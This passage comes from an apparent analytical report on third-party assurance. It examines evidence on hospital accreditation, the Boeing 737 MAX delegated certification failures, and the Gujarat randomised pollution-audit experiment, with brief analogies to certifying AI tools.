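Risk adjustment also can't make up for missing data on how ill each patient was. Billing records show that a patient had heart failure, but not whether they arrived walking or barely breathing. Adjusting for hospital size removes some of this bias if small accredited hospitals and small state-inspected ones receive similarly sick patients. If the accredited ones receive sicker patients, the study understates their advantage.

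### How selection can create or hide a difference

Lam and colleagues expected a selection effect to favor accredited hospitals. Hospitals choose whether to seek accreditation, and those with more money are probably more likely to do so. Those hospitals may also have better equipment and more nurses, which would lower their death rates whether or not they were accredited.

Suppose there are 1,000 hospitals with equal numbers of equally sick patients. Half the hospitals are well funded, and 9 percent of their patients die. The rest are poorly funded, and 11 percent of their patients die. Accreditation has no effect on care, but well-funded hospitals are more likely to apply for it.

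| | Accredited | Not accredited |
|---|---|---|
| Well funded | 400 hospitals, 9% die | 100 hospitals, 9% die |
| Poorly funded | 100 hospitals, 11% die | 400 hospitals, 11% die |
| All hospitals | 9.4% die | 10.6% die |

The accredited hospitals have a death rate 1.2 points lower, even though accreditation prevented no deaths. A researcher who knew each hospital's funding could compare accredited and unaccredited hospitals with the same level of funding and would find no difference. If the researcher knew only hospital size, comparing hospitals of similar size would remove some of the false advantage, depending on how closely size tracks funding.

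Now suppose the accredited hospitals also get sicker patients, enough to add 1.2 points to their death rate. The two groups would then have the same death rate. The rates would also match if accreditation did save lives and the patients were even sicker. The small differences Lam and colleagues found could therefore mean that accreditation does very little, or that larger effects cancel out. The study makes a big advantage over state inspection unlikely among small hospitals, but it can't rule one out.

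In the imaginary example, a patient should still choose an accredited hospital because its death rate is lower. But a law requiring the other 500 hospitals to get accredited would save no lives, and the certificate would no longer help patients choose because every hospital would have one. Buyers and lawmakers could face the same problem with certified AI tools if the vendors that apply are mostly those whose tools already work well.

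### Comparing rival accreditors

Comparing only hospitals that chose accreditation removes part of the selection problem. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 946 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with 97 accredited by DNV. All had at least 250 beds, so the objection about tiny rural hospitals doesn't apply. Of 24 measures, including infections, deaths and readmissions, 23 showed no significant difference. The exception was the death rate from heart failure, which was 11.1 percent in Joint Commission hospitals and 11.7 percent in DNV hospitals.

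With 24 tests at the usual 0.05 threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result. However, *Association between hospital accrediting agencies and hospital outcomes of care*, which used 2018 data, also found a difference in heart-failure deaths between the two accreditors' hospitals, so the difference may be real. Kayfes did not adjust for hospital characteristics such as teaching status, which could explain the difference.

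DNV inspects hospitals every year and requires them to meet a general standard for quality management, while the Joint Commission inspects about every three years against its own standards. If these differences mattered much to patients, outcomes would probably have differed between the two groups of hospitals. Lam and colleagues also found no consistent difference between the Joint Commission's hospitals and those of other accreditors. But neither comparison can show whether accreditation itself works, because outcomes could be similar across accreditors whether or not accreditation helps patients.

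### Whether a good inspection result predicts good care

The best American evidence for accreditation concerns the treatment patients receive, not whether they survive. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) tracked 16 measures from 2004 to 2008 at 2,917 hospitals that held Joint Commission accreditation throughout and 762 that never held it. Each measure was the share of eligible patients who received recommended care, such as aspirin on arrival after a heart attack. After adjustment for size, location and starting level, the accredited hospitals' overall score rose by 16.1 points and the others' by 12.0. On 13 of the 16 measures, accredited hospitals were also more likely to score at least 90 percent in 2008.

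Most of the researchers worked for the Joint Commission, which had helped develop the measures and had required the hospitals it accredited to report them since 2002. Those hospitals therefore had an extra reason to focus on the steps being measured, although their scores did not affect their accreditation. The researchers also left out 907 hospitals with missing data, which were more often small, rural and unaccredited. They acknowledged that the accredited hospitals might have done well even without accreditation.

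Better scores of this kind may have little effect on death rates. In 2008, 96 percent of heart-attack patients at accredited hospitals received aspirin on arrival, compared with 89 percent at non-accredited hospitals. If going without a treatment raised a patient's risk of death from 10 to 12 percent, a seven-point difference in the share of patients treated would change a hospital's death rate by only about 0.14 percentage points. Lam and colleagues could easily have missed an effect that small.

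Denmark required all its public hospitals to join a national accreditation programme, so hospitals that expected to do badly could not opt out. In *Hospital accreditation*, Falstie-Jensen studied 31 of these hospitals and about 277,000 patients. Eleven hospitals received full accreditation at the first decision, and 20 received partial accreditation because inspectors had found more unmet standards. Within 30 days, 4.14 percent of patients at the fully accredited hospitals died, compared with 4.28 percent at the partially accredited ones.

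After adjustment for age, diagnosis, other illnesses and three more patient characteristics, the odds of death were 17 percent lower at the fully accredited hospitals (confidence interval 4 to 28 percent). The raw death rates were almost equal, so nearly all of this difference comes from the adjustment. The Danish registers also lack data on the severity of each illness. Falstie-Jensen argues that better data would probably not reverse the result, because adjusting for the known characteristics generally strengthened it. This argument is reasonable, but its conclusion is not certain. The accreditor, where Falstie-Jensen had worked, helped fund the research.

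Some individual standards seem to have mattered more than the overall result. One required staff to watch for critical changes in a patient's condition and act on them. Among patients admitted with acute critical conditions, the odds of death were about half as high at hospitals that met this standard. But only three hospitals failed it, so something else about them could explain the difference.

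A later study, *Consecutive cycles of hospital accreditation* (Falstie-Jensen, Bogh and Johnsen, 2018), compared hospitals that did well in two successive rounds of inspection with hospitals that did badly in both. The raw death rates were further apart than in the earlier study, at 3.95 and 4.39 percent. The adjusted odds of death were 26 percent higher at the hospitals with persistently low compliance, but readmissions were no different. This result is more convincing than the earlier one because a hospital that does badly twice is less likely to have simply had a strict inspector.

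The Danish studies are good evidence that detailed inspection results predict how well a hospital treats its patients, but much weaker evidence that accreditation improves hospitals. In the first study, most of the patient data came from before the hospital received its result, so the result can't have caused most of the difference, though preparing for the inspection might have.

All 31 hospitals eventually received accreditation, after the weaker ones had sent more documents or had a return visit. Patients therefore couldn't use the final certificate to tell which hospital was better. The useful information was in the list of unmet standards, which is a reason to publish inspectors' findings as well as whether a hospital passes.

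### Accreditation compared with no accreditation

State teams inspected every hospital in Lam and colleagues' comparison group, so the study can't show whether accreditation is better than no outside inspection. There is some evidence from other countries, although unaccredited hospitals there may still face other government oversight.

Before Denmark's national accreditation programme, some of its hospitals had paid foreign accreditors, including the Joint Commission's international branch. *Accreditation and improvement in process quality of care* (Bogh, Falstie-Jensen and colleagues, 2015) found that treatment for stroke, heart failure and ulcers improved by 9.9 points at those hospitals and by 13.7 points at unaccredited hospitals. This counts against the idea that accreditation drives improvement, though the accredited hospitals would have had less room to improve if they started from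 a higher level.

Hospitals went through the new national accreditation programme at different times, so researchers could track care week by week before, during and after accreditation. According to *Improvement in quality of hospital care during accreditation* (2016), care was improving throughout. The overall pace of improvement did not change significantly when accreditation started, but it increased for the kinds of care that had been below target. After accreditation, improvement continued more slowly.

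Results elsewhere conflict. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* reports that fewer heart-attack and stroke patients died at South Korean hospitals after accreditation than before it, but treatment may also have improved for other reasons over the same period. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* used comparison hospitals to account for such trends and found no significant overall benefit. Deaths in hospital may have risen, and the researchers could not establish why.

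Random assignment would deal with selection, because chance would decide which hospitals enter the programme. *The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Salmon, Heavens and colleagues, 2003) reports a randomised trial in 20 South African public hospitals. Accreditation improved compliance with the accreditor's own standards, but results on eight other indicators of quality were mixed, so it is much less clear that patients benefited.

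Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, reviewed 76 studies, only one of which was a randomised trial. They judged 15 of the 20 adequate studies of clinical outcomes positive, five neutral and none negative. On treatment and other measures of performance, 18 studies were positive and eight neutral. The Joint Commission's own search, which Pellegrini cites, found that 135 of 170 studies favoured accreditation or certification.

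These counts give a study of one hospital the same weight as a study of 4,400, and 21 of the 76 studies covered a single hospital. "Clinical outcomes" also included length of stay, for which the evidence was consistently favourable. The studies disagreed about deaths, and accreditation had no consistent relationship with readmissions or patient satisfaction. Studies that find no effect may also be harder to publish. The review lists Saudi Arabia's hospital accreditor among its affiliations, though it openly acknowledges that its evidence could not establish cause and effect.

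Denmark decided in 2015 to phase out accreditation of its public hospitals in favour of national quality goals and joint improvement projects. *From accreditation to quality improvement* (Uggerby, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) reports that results have since improved in several important clinical areas. It doesn't claim that the new programme caused this, and care had also been improving under accreditation. But the change did not lead to an obvious general decline.

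### What happens while inspectors are in the building

*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) avoids much of the selection problem by comparing each hospital with itself. It covers 1,984 hospitals that the Joint Commission inspected between 2008 and 2012, and compares Medicare patients admitted during the inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before or the three weeks after. Patients could not choose an inspection week, and the two groups were similar in age, illness and treatment.

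Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent in the surrounding weeks. The adjusted difference was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions, with a wide confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.22 points. The researchers also assigned fake inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and mortality fell more during the real inspections than in 99.5 percent of these trials. At major teaching hospitals, the adjusted fall was 0.38 points, about 6 percent of their usual death rate.

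Barnett and colleagues found that mortality fell at the start of the inspection week and returned to its earlier level when the week ended.

It is unclear what the staff did differently. Neither the bowel infections the researchers tracked nor their other measures of patient safety changed significantly. Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article about the study, reports that the researchers suspect doctors and nurses were more careful because someone was watching. Barnett compared this to drivers who slow down when they see a police car.

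The inspectors' presence can explain the fall. A change in approval can't, because the hospitals were already accredited before the inspections and generally remained so afterward. This suggests that being watched improves care, at least for a few days, but it isn't evidence about whether accreditation does. The study also can't detect any benefit that lasts all year. If the possibility of a surprise visit keeps staff careful every week, the weeks before and after an inspection already include that benefit.

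The inspection-week result is compatible with the weak findings on accreditation overall. A hospital inspected once every three years has inspectors in the building for about one week in 156. A fall of 0.12 points in that week lowers its average death rate over the three years by less than 0.001 points, which no comparison of hospitals could detect. To keep the benefit, a hospital would need some form of observation all year round, and nobody has tested whether staff would stay as alert once they were used to it.

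## Boeing and the aviation regulator: certification by the maker's own staff

In the United States, an aircraft manufacturer's employees can certify parts of its planes on the government's behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every airliner design, gives them this authority through its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. The programme is therefore both self-assessment and delegated assurance. Boeing's 737 MAX went through it between 2012 and 2017. Two of the planes later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

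### Who appoints and pays the certifiers

An airliner's design needs a type certificate, and each finished plane needs an airworthiness certificate. The FAA can delegate work on both. Much of the public evidence on how delegation worked at Boeing comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

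Boeing had about 1,500 "authorised representatives", employees who were supposed to represent the FAA when deciding whether a design or part met its rules. Boeing appointed, supervised and paid them. Under the older system, many of these engineers also worked for manufacturers, but the FAA appointed them and each had a contact at the agency. The FAA created the newer system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in 2005 and finished introducing it in 2009. Under ODA, Boeing managers and advisers stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions reaching the agency. An engineer who had served under both systems told the Seattle Times that certifiers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone.

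The FAA issues the type certificate and is meant to keep the riskiest work, such as safety-critical systems and novel designs. On the MAX, it increased the share of certification tasks it delegated to Boeing from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the plane. Because the tasks varied in importance, which ones it delegated matters more than how many. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a review by American and foreign aviation authorities, the FAA first kept safety documents for the new flight-control software and later delegated them to Boeing.

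The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. It could assign two technical people to each Boeing aircraft programme.

### The first assessment of MCAS

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. The plane had two sensors on its sides that measured the angle at which the wings met the air, but MCAS used only one of them. If the angle was too steep, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. If that one sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight.

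In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation, and called the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots respond within four seconds. The slow reaction was a good reason to test more pilots, though one pilot's result doesn't prove that a design is unsafe. At least four authorised representatives knew about the result. The House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and Boeing said it had no duty to share the documents that recorded it.

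At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed with the plan. Boeing later told the committee that staff had simply decided to keep the name MCAS, but the minutes show that they meant to use the name only internally.

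Training mattered to Boeing because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had 200 planes on firm order and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

AIN (2020) reports that Boeing's engineers let MCAS rely on a single sensor because the company's safety analysis did not rate the system's risk as catastrophic. Boeing also told the FAA that MCAS would seldom activate, so the agency didn't review it in detail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). In 2015 an authorised representative asked colleagues whether the failure of one sensor could make MCAS malfunction, but Boeing did not change the design.

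### The stronger version

In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a change that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed, because the plane's behaviour near a stall had to meet FAA requirements. One of them, chief project engineer Michael Teal, later told the committee he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond.

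Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The official who agreed thought MCAS still had its original design, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with its request to change the manual.

After making MCAS stronger, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. The Bend Bulletin's *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing's 737 Max crisis* reports that FAA rules didn't require Boeing to submit a new review. In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a pilot on a test flight, an authorised representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. Boeing concluded that there was "No real requirement violation" and made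 small adjustments, and the concerns never reached the FAA.

The FAA also had some of the information and failed to use it. Its test pilots knew about the stronger version of the flight control system because it affected flights they took part in, but they didn't tell the office responsible for pilot training or the one overseeing Boeing. An update to Boeing's certification plans would have alerted the oversight office, but Boeing didn't make one. The agency received Boeing's formal risk assessment only a few months before approval. FAA managers said such timing was not unusual, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

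The FAA certified the MAX on 8 March 2017. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

Boeing's staff had therefore noticed the main dangers years before anyone died. They had the expertise and access that make self-assessment attractive, but the company failed to properly report and fix what they found. An independent evaluator with Boeing's internal test results might well have demanded a redesign, but one who saw only what Boeing submitted could easily have missed the problem, as the FAA did.

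### The crashes

On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser controls. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but not this remedy. The next day, with a different crew flying, MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people.

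Some critics blamed the airlines' maintenance and training. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and better maintenance might have prevented its crash. But both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours, and their manual didn't explain MCAS.

The planes also had an alert to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but it didn't work on more than 80 percent of the MAX fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, and an authorised representative accepted a plan to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing had delivered about 200 planes with the fault by the time of the Lion Air crash. The FAA said afterwards that its safety rules did not require the alert, but that it had to work because it was part of the approved design. This was a failure to check that finished planes matched their certificate.

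### Evidence of pressure

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of those who replied, 39 percent perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the House committee. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they knew about the results but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

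People with a grievance may be more likely to answer a survey, and frightened people less likely, so the figures may not be representative. The committee's report also describes the same 39 percent in one place as representatives who had experienced undue pressure and in another as those who perceived "potential" pressure, which is a weaker claim. The survey also can't show that pressure changed any decision about MCAS.

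The FAA interviewed 32 Boeing staff between May and July 2021, Stars and Stripes (2021) reports. About 35 percent, or 11 people, raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to Aviación al Día's *FAA probing whether Boeing employees being pressured* (2021). CBS News reports that one described having to explain to a manager why they couldn't approve something, after which the company looked for another engineer who would. Boeing could look for a different approver among its own staff, whereas a hospital that dislikes its accreditor has to find another organisation.

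The FAA has also alleged that Boeing interfered with its certifiers between September 2018 and May 2019, and that staff in two ODA units reported to managers outside the approved structure. It proposed a penalty of $1.07 million, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

There is good evidence that some certifiers were under pressure, but it is less clear that pressure explains what happened with MCAS. Representatives raised concerns with their colleagues, and the rules didn't require them to report those concerns to the FAA. Even a certifier who felt no pressure could have followed the rules without telling the FAA.

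FAA employees don't depend on Boeing for their pay, but they had similar complaints about their own managers. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the FAA's certification service said that outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. The survey went to 7,147 staff across the wider safety organisation, and only a quarter replied. During the MAX's certification, at least six FAA specialists refused to endorse Boeing's approach to protecting the rudder cable from engine fragments, and senior managers overruled them.

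An earlier dispute concerned the lithium batteries on Boeing's 787. A former FAA engineer, Michael Collins, testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing them in a steel container. FAA managers left the decision to Boeing's certifiers, who accepted the batteries without one. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and then required a steel container. Moving the decision from Boeing to the FAA would therefore not have made it independent if FAA managers still deferred to Boeing.

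### The defence of delegation

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same. Flying became very safe over that time. In August 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95 percent in 20 years. US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, when the country had more than 10 million commercial flights a year.

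This record makes it hard to argue that delegation in general produces dangerous planes, but it is weaker evidence that ODA in particular is safe. Airliners fly for decades, so many of the planes in those figures were approved before the programme was fully in place. Better training, maintenance and air traffic control also save lives. The record of US airlines also excludes both MAX crashes, because the planes belonged to foreign airlines. The FAA grounded two Boeing models that had gone through ODA, the 787 and the MAX, each within about two years of certifying it.

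The staffing argument is stronger, because twenty-four FAA engineers could not have done the work of 1,500 Boeing representatives, and Boeing's engineers knew the planes better. But the same shortage made it hard for the FAA to supervise those representatives. Its reviews of ODA work often found paperwork errors rather than problems with critical systems, much as Medicare's scores for hospital accreditors measured paperwork.

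Republicans on the House committee called its report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Two of their leaders argued in a statement published by AJOT that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind its decisions should be reexamined. They are partly right, since Boeing broke no rule in several of the worst episodes. But the Democrats' criticism of delegation has support from the Department of Transportation OIG, which also found that Boeing's ODA structure did not ensure its certifiers were independent enough.

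### What the rest of the aviation system supplied

Aviation has other protections when certification fails. International rules require an investigation after a fatal airliner crash, and investigators can use data from flight recorders. They linked both MAX crashes to false sensor readings and MCAS. Families and airlines can sue. Regulators can ground an entire fleet, and the MAX was still grounded 18 months after the second crash.

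These protections mostly take effect after people have died. The FAA left the MAX in service after the Lion Air crash and took more than two months to begin reviewing its certification of MCAS. It grounded the plane three days after the Ethiopian crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

Penalties did little to deter Boeing beforehand either. In 2015 it settled a group of FAA enforcement cases for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if it broke the agreement. Its gross profits exceeded $80 billion over the period when most of the violations occurred. The discount Boeing might have to give Southwest was far larger than the fine and depended directly on the FAA's decision about training.

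Still, two crashes of a new aircraft model were impossible to ignore, and investigators could establish what had happened. A hospital alert tool that misses a patient leaves no comparable physical evidence to investigate. Internal safety teams at AI companies do similar work to Boeing's certifiers, but with much less outside oversight and investigation.

### The 2020 law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including how any system that can change the plane's flight path without a pilot's command might fail, which would cover MCAS. Before the FAA delegates compliance findings on critical design features, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA must also approve each new ODA certifier, and supervisors who interfere with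 certifiers can face civil penalties.

Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* explains that certifiers also get FAA advisers they can take concerns to. Boeing has surveyed the certifiers again but has not released the full results, so the public can't tell whether the 39 percent has fallen.

These changes directly address much of what went wrong, but Boeing still selects the candidates and pays them. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its certifiers in a way that reduced opportunities for interference, according to The Air Current. The certifiers could still face retaliation, however, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*. In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's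 recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing.

### The door plug and Boeing's powers in 2026

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-air. This was a production failure, unlike the design fault in MCAS. The FAA capped MAX production at 38 planes a month. It had already taken back from Boeing the power to certify finished planes as airworthy, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. So FAA inspectors had presumably cleared the Alaska plane themselves, which shows that government inspectors can also miss a dangerous fault just before delivery.

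Some Boeing production workers were allowed to inspect the quality of their own work, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024). The Department of Transportation OIG (2024) found that FAA managers had asked to expand Boeing's delegated powers without knowing that colleagues were still investigating allegations of undue pressure at Boeing. AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) reports that the FAA also had no criteria for deciding when to restore delegated powers.

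In September 2025, Boeing and the FAA began certifying finished planes in alternate weeks. The FAA said the two sides were making similar findings, and since 20 July 2026 it has again allowed Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 jets (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*; Corry, 2026, *US FAA to allow Boeing self certify ALL of its B737 MAX*).

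The trial is some evidence that Boeing's inspectors can do this job. But they and the FAA's inspectors took turns inspecting different planes, with no back-check, so similar findings can't show how many faults either side missed. Boeing's inspectors also knew that the FAA was deciding whether to restore their powers, which gave them a reason to be unusually careful.

The restored power covers finished planes, not the approval of new designs. The FAA still oversees Boeing's factories and limits MAX production, though by summer 2026 it had raised the cap to 47 a month. Its head, Bryan Bedford, said government inspectors could now spend more time looking for defects earlier in manufacturing. That is sensible, given that the final check missed the door plug defect.

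## Pollution audits in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays the auditor

In 2009 and 2010, economists stopped about half of 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat from choosing and paying their own pollution auditors, while the rest continued to do so. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that under the new system false claims of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and that the factories then polluted less. American hospital accreditors also collect fees from the hospitals they inspect, but nobody has tested whether changing who pays them would make them miss fewer faults.

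### The old audit market

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting factories to send a yearly audit to the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under this system, each factory in the study hired and paid a private auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure its air and water pollution. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

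Auditors and factories told the researchers that some auditors would sell a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Factories under the old system paid 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the scheme because the regulator never acted on the reports. The court refused in 2010 and told the regulator to put the data to "meaningful use", according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

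The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit, which for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of that limit, and only 7 percent were above it. When independent teams measured the same pollutant at these factories, only 19 percent of their readings were in that band and 59 percent were over the limit. The independent readings weigh against innocent explanations for the clustering, such as factories cleaning up just enough to comply or the government choosing a limit that most could narrowly meet.

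Across the pollutants both groups measured, 56 percent of the independent readings were within the limit. The auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher. Some factories were also much cleaner than their auditors had reported. This misreporting did not help the client, and it probably happened because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

### What the researchers changed

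The researchers worked with the regulator to put 233 randomly chosen factories under a new audit system, while 240 stayed under the old one. They randomly assigned an auditor to each factory in the new system, so a factory could no longer choose a lenient one.

The researchers paid these auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund they had raised for the study. The factory paid nothing, and the fee didn't depend on the findings.

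Staff from engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not which readings the colleges would choose.

In the second year the researchers began paying auditors for accuracy, ranking them by how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

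To compare the two systems, the researchers also back-checked a sample of factories under the old system near the end of the second year. They did not warn the auditors of these factories or base their pay on the results.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Under the old system, auditors overstated the share of compliant readings by 28.8 percentage points. The new system cut this by 23.4 points, or 81 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 16 to 31 points. Some false reporting continued. For boiler smoke, 39 percent of auditors' readings under the new system were just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the back-check readings.

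The result doesn't seem to have come from better auditors volunteering for the new system. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory in the new system than at one in the old system. The improvement was less certain when the researchers compared these firms' readings directly with back-checks, because the sample was much smaller.

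About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.41. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network that took part in the trial, reports an overall fall of 28 percent.

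The evidence that factories became cleaner is weaker than the evidence that auditors reported more honestly. Part of the estimated fall in pollution comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.23. They argue against capping because those factories had a history of high readings, which is a good reason to think the extreme readings are real.

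The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and many of them were so far over the limit that a large cut still left them breaking the law. They also risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported their pollution honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70 percent of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities. For readings less than 50 percent over the limit, the share was under 10 percent.

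About 30 percent of factories in each group filed no audit in a typical year, and the dirtiest factories under the old system may have been especially likely not to file. Honest auditors can't help if a factory never lets them report, though the final pollution survey covered these factories too.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits, mostly from less pollution. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions and leave out some cleanup costs.

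### When honesty pays

An auditor who finds a factory over the limit can report the true reading or a favourable one. Let *G* be what the auditor gains from the favourable report, *q* the chance that a back-check exposes it, and *P* the penalty if that happens. Honesty pays when the expected penalty is larger than the gain:

*q × P > G*

Suppose a reputation for leniency earns an auditor 60,000 rupees in extra future fees, and inventing the readings saves 20,000 rupees in measurement costs, so *G* is 80,000 rupees. If the regulator catches the auditor, it strikes them off, and they lose 250,000 rupees in future profits. Under random assignment, factories can't choose their auditor, so a lenient reputation is worth less. If it is then worth 10,000 rupees, from clients outside the scheme, *G* falls to 30,000 rupees.

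| Invented example | Gain (*G*) | Chance of exposure (*q*) | Penalty (*P*) | Expected penalty | Better choice for the auditor | Chance needed to make honesty pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 80,000 | 2% | 250,000 | 5,000 | Favourable report | 32% |
| Back-checks only | 80,000 | 20% | 250,000 | 50,000 | Favourable report | 32% |
| Random assignment only | 30,000 | 2% | 250,000 | 5,000 | Favourable report | 12% |
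| Both | 30,000 | 20% | 250,000 | 50,000 | Honest report | 12% |
| Both, with a weak penalty | 30,000 | 20% | 100,000 | 20,000 | Favourable report | 30% |

With these numbers, neither reform works alone, and the two together fail if the penalty is too small. But if the regulator exposed 35 percent of false reports, for example, back-checks would be enough without random assignment.

The factory can also offer a bribe. When both reforms are in place with the full penalty, honesty is worth 20,000 rupees more to the auditor than lying, so a larger bribe would make lying more profitable. The working-paper version of the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2012), includes a formal model in which a factory chooses the cheapest option among cleaning up, accepting a fine and buying a false report. A factory facing a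 fine of 15,000 rupees would not pay a bribe of more than 20,000 to avoid it, but one facing closure probably would.

Harsher penalties for polluters can therefore increase the demand for false reports unless the regulator also gets better at catching dishonest auditors. The working paper has some evidence for this. Under the old system, auditors most often gave false readings for the pollutants that the regulator cited most often when it took action against factories.

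### What the experiment cannot separate

The researchers introduced random assignment, the central fund, the higher fee and back-checks together. They thought the sample was too small to test each one separately, and that some would not work alone. The trial therefore can't show how much each part contributed, or whether changing who pays the auditor would be enough on its own.

The higher fee probably did little by itself. The new system paid auditors about 21,000 rupees more per audit than factories had paid under the old one, but doing the measurements properly cost an estimated 26,000 rupees more than skipping them. Without back-checks, an auditor could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings.

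The accuracy bonus came a year later, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but something else could have changed at the same time. The working paper also found that, after adjustment for trends, the share of readings reported as compliant rose by 7 percentage points that year, although more honest reporting should have lowered it. Duflo and colleagues attribute the rise to the adjustment, which may be right, but the finding still weakens the case for the bonus.

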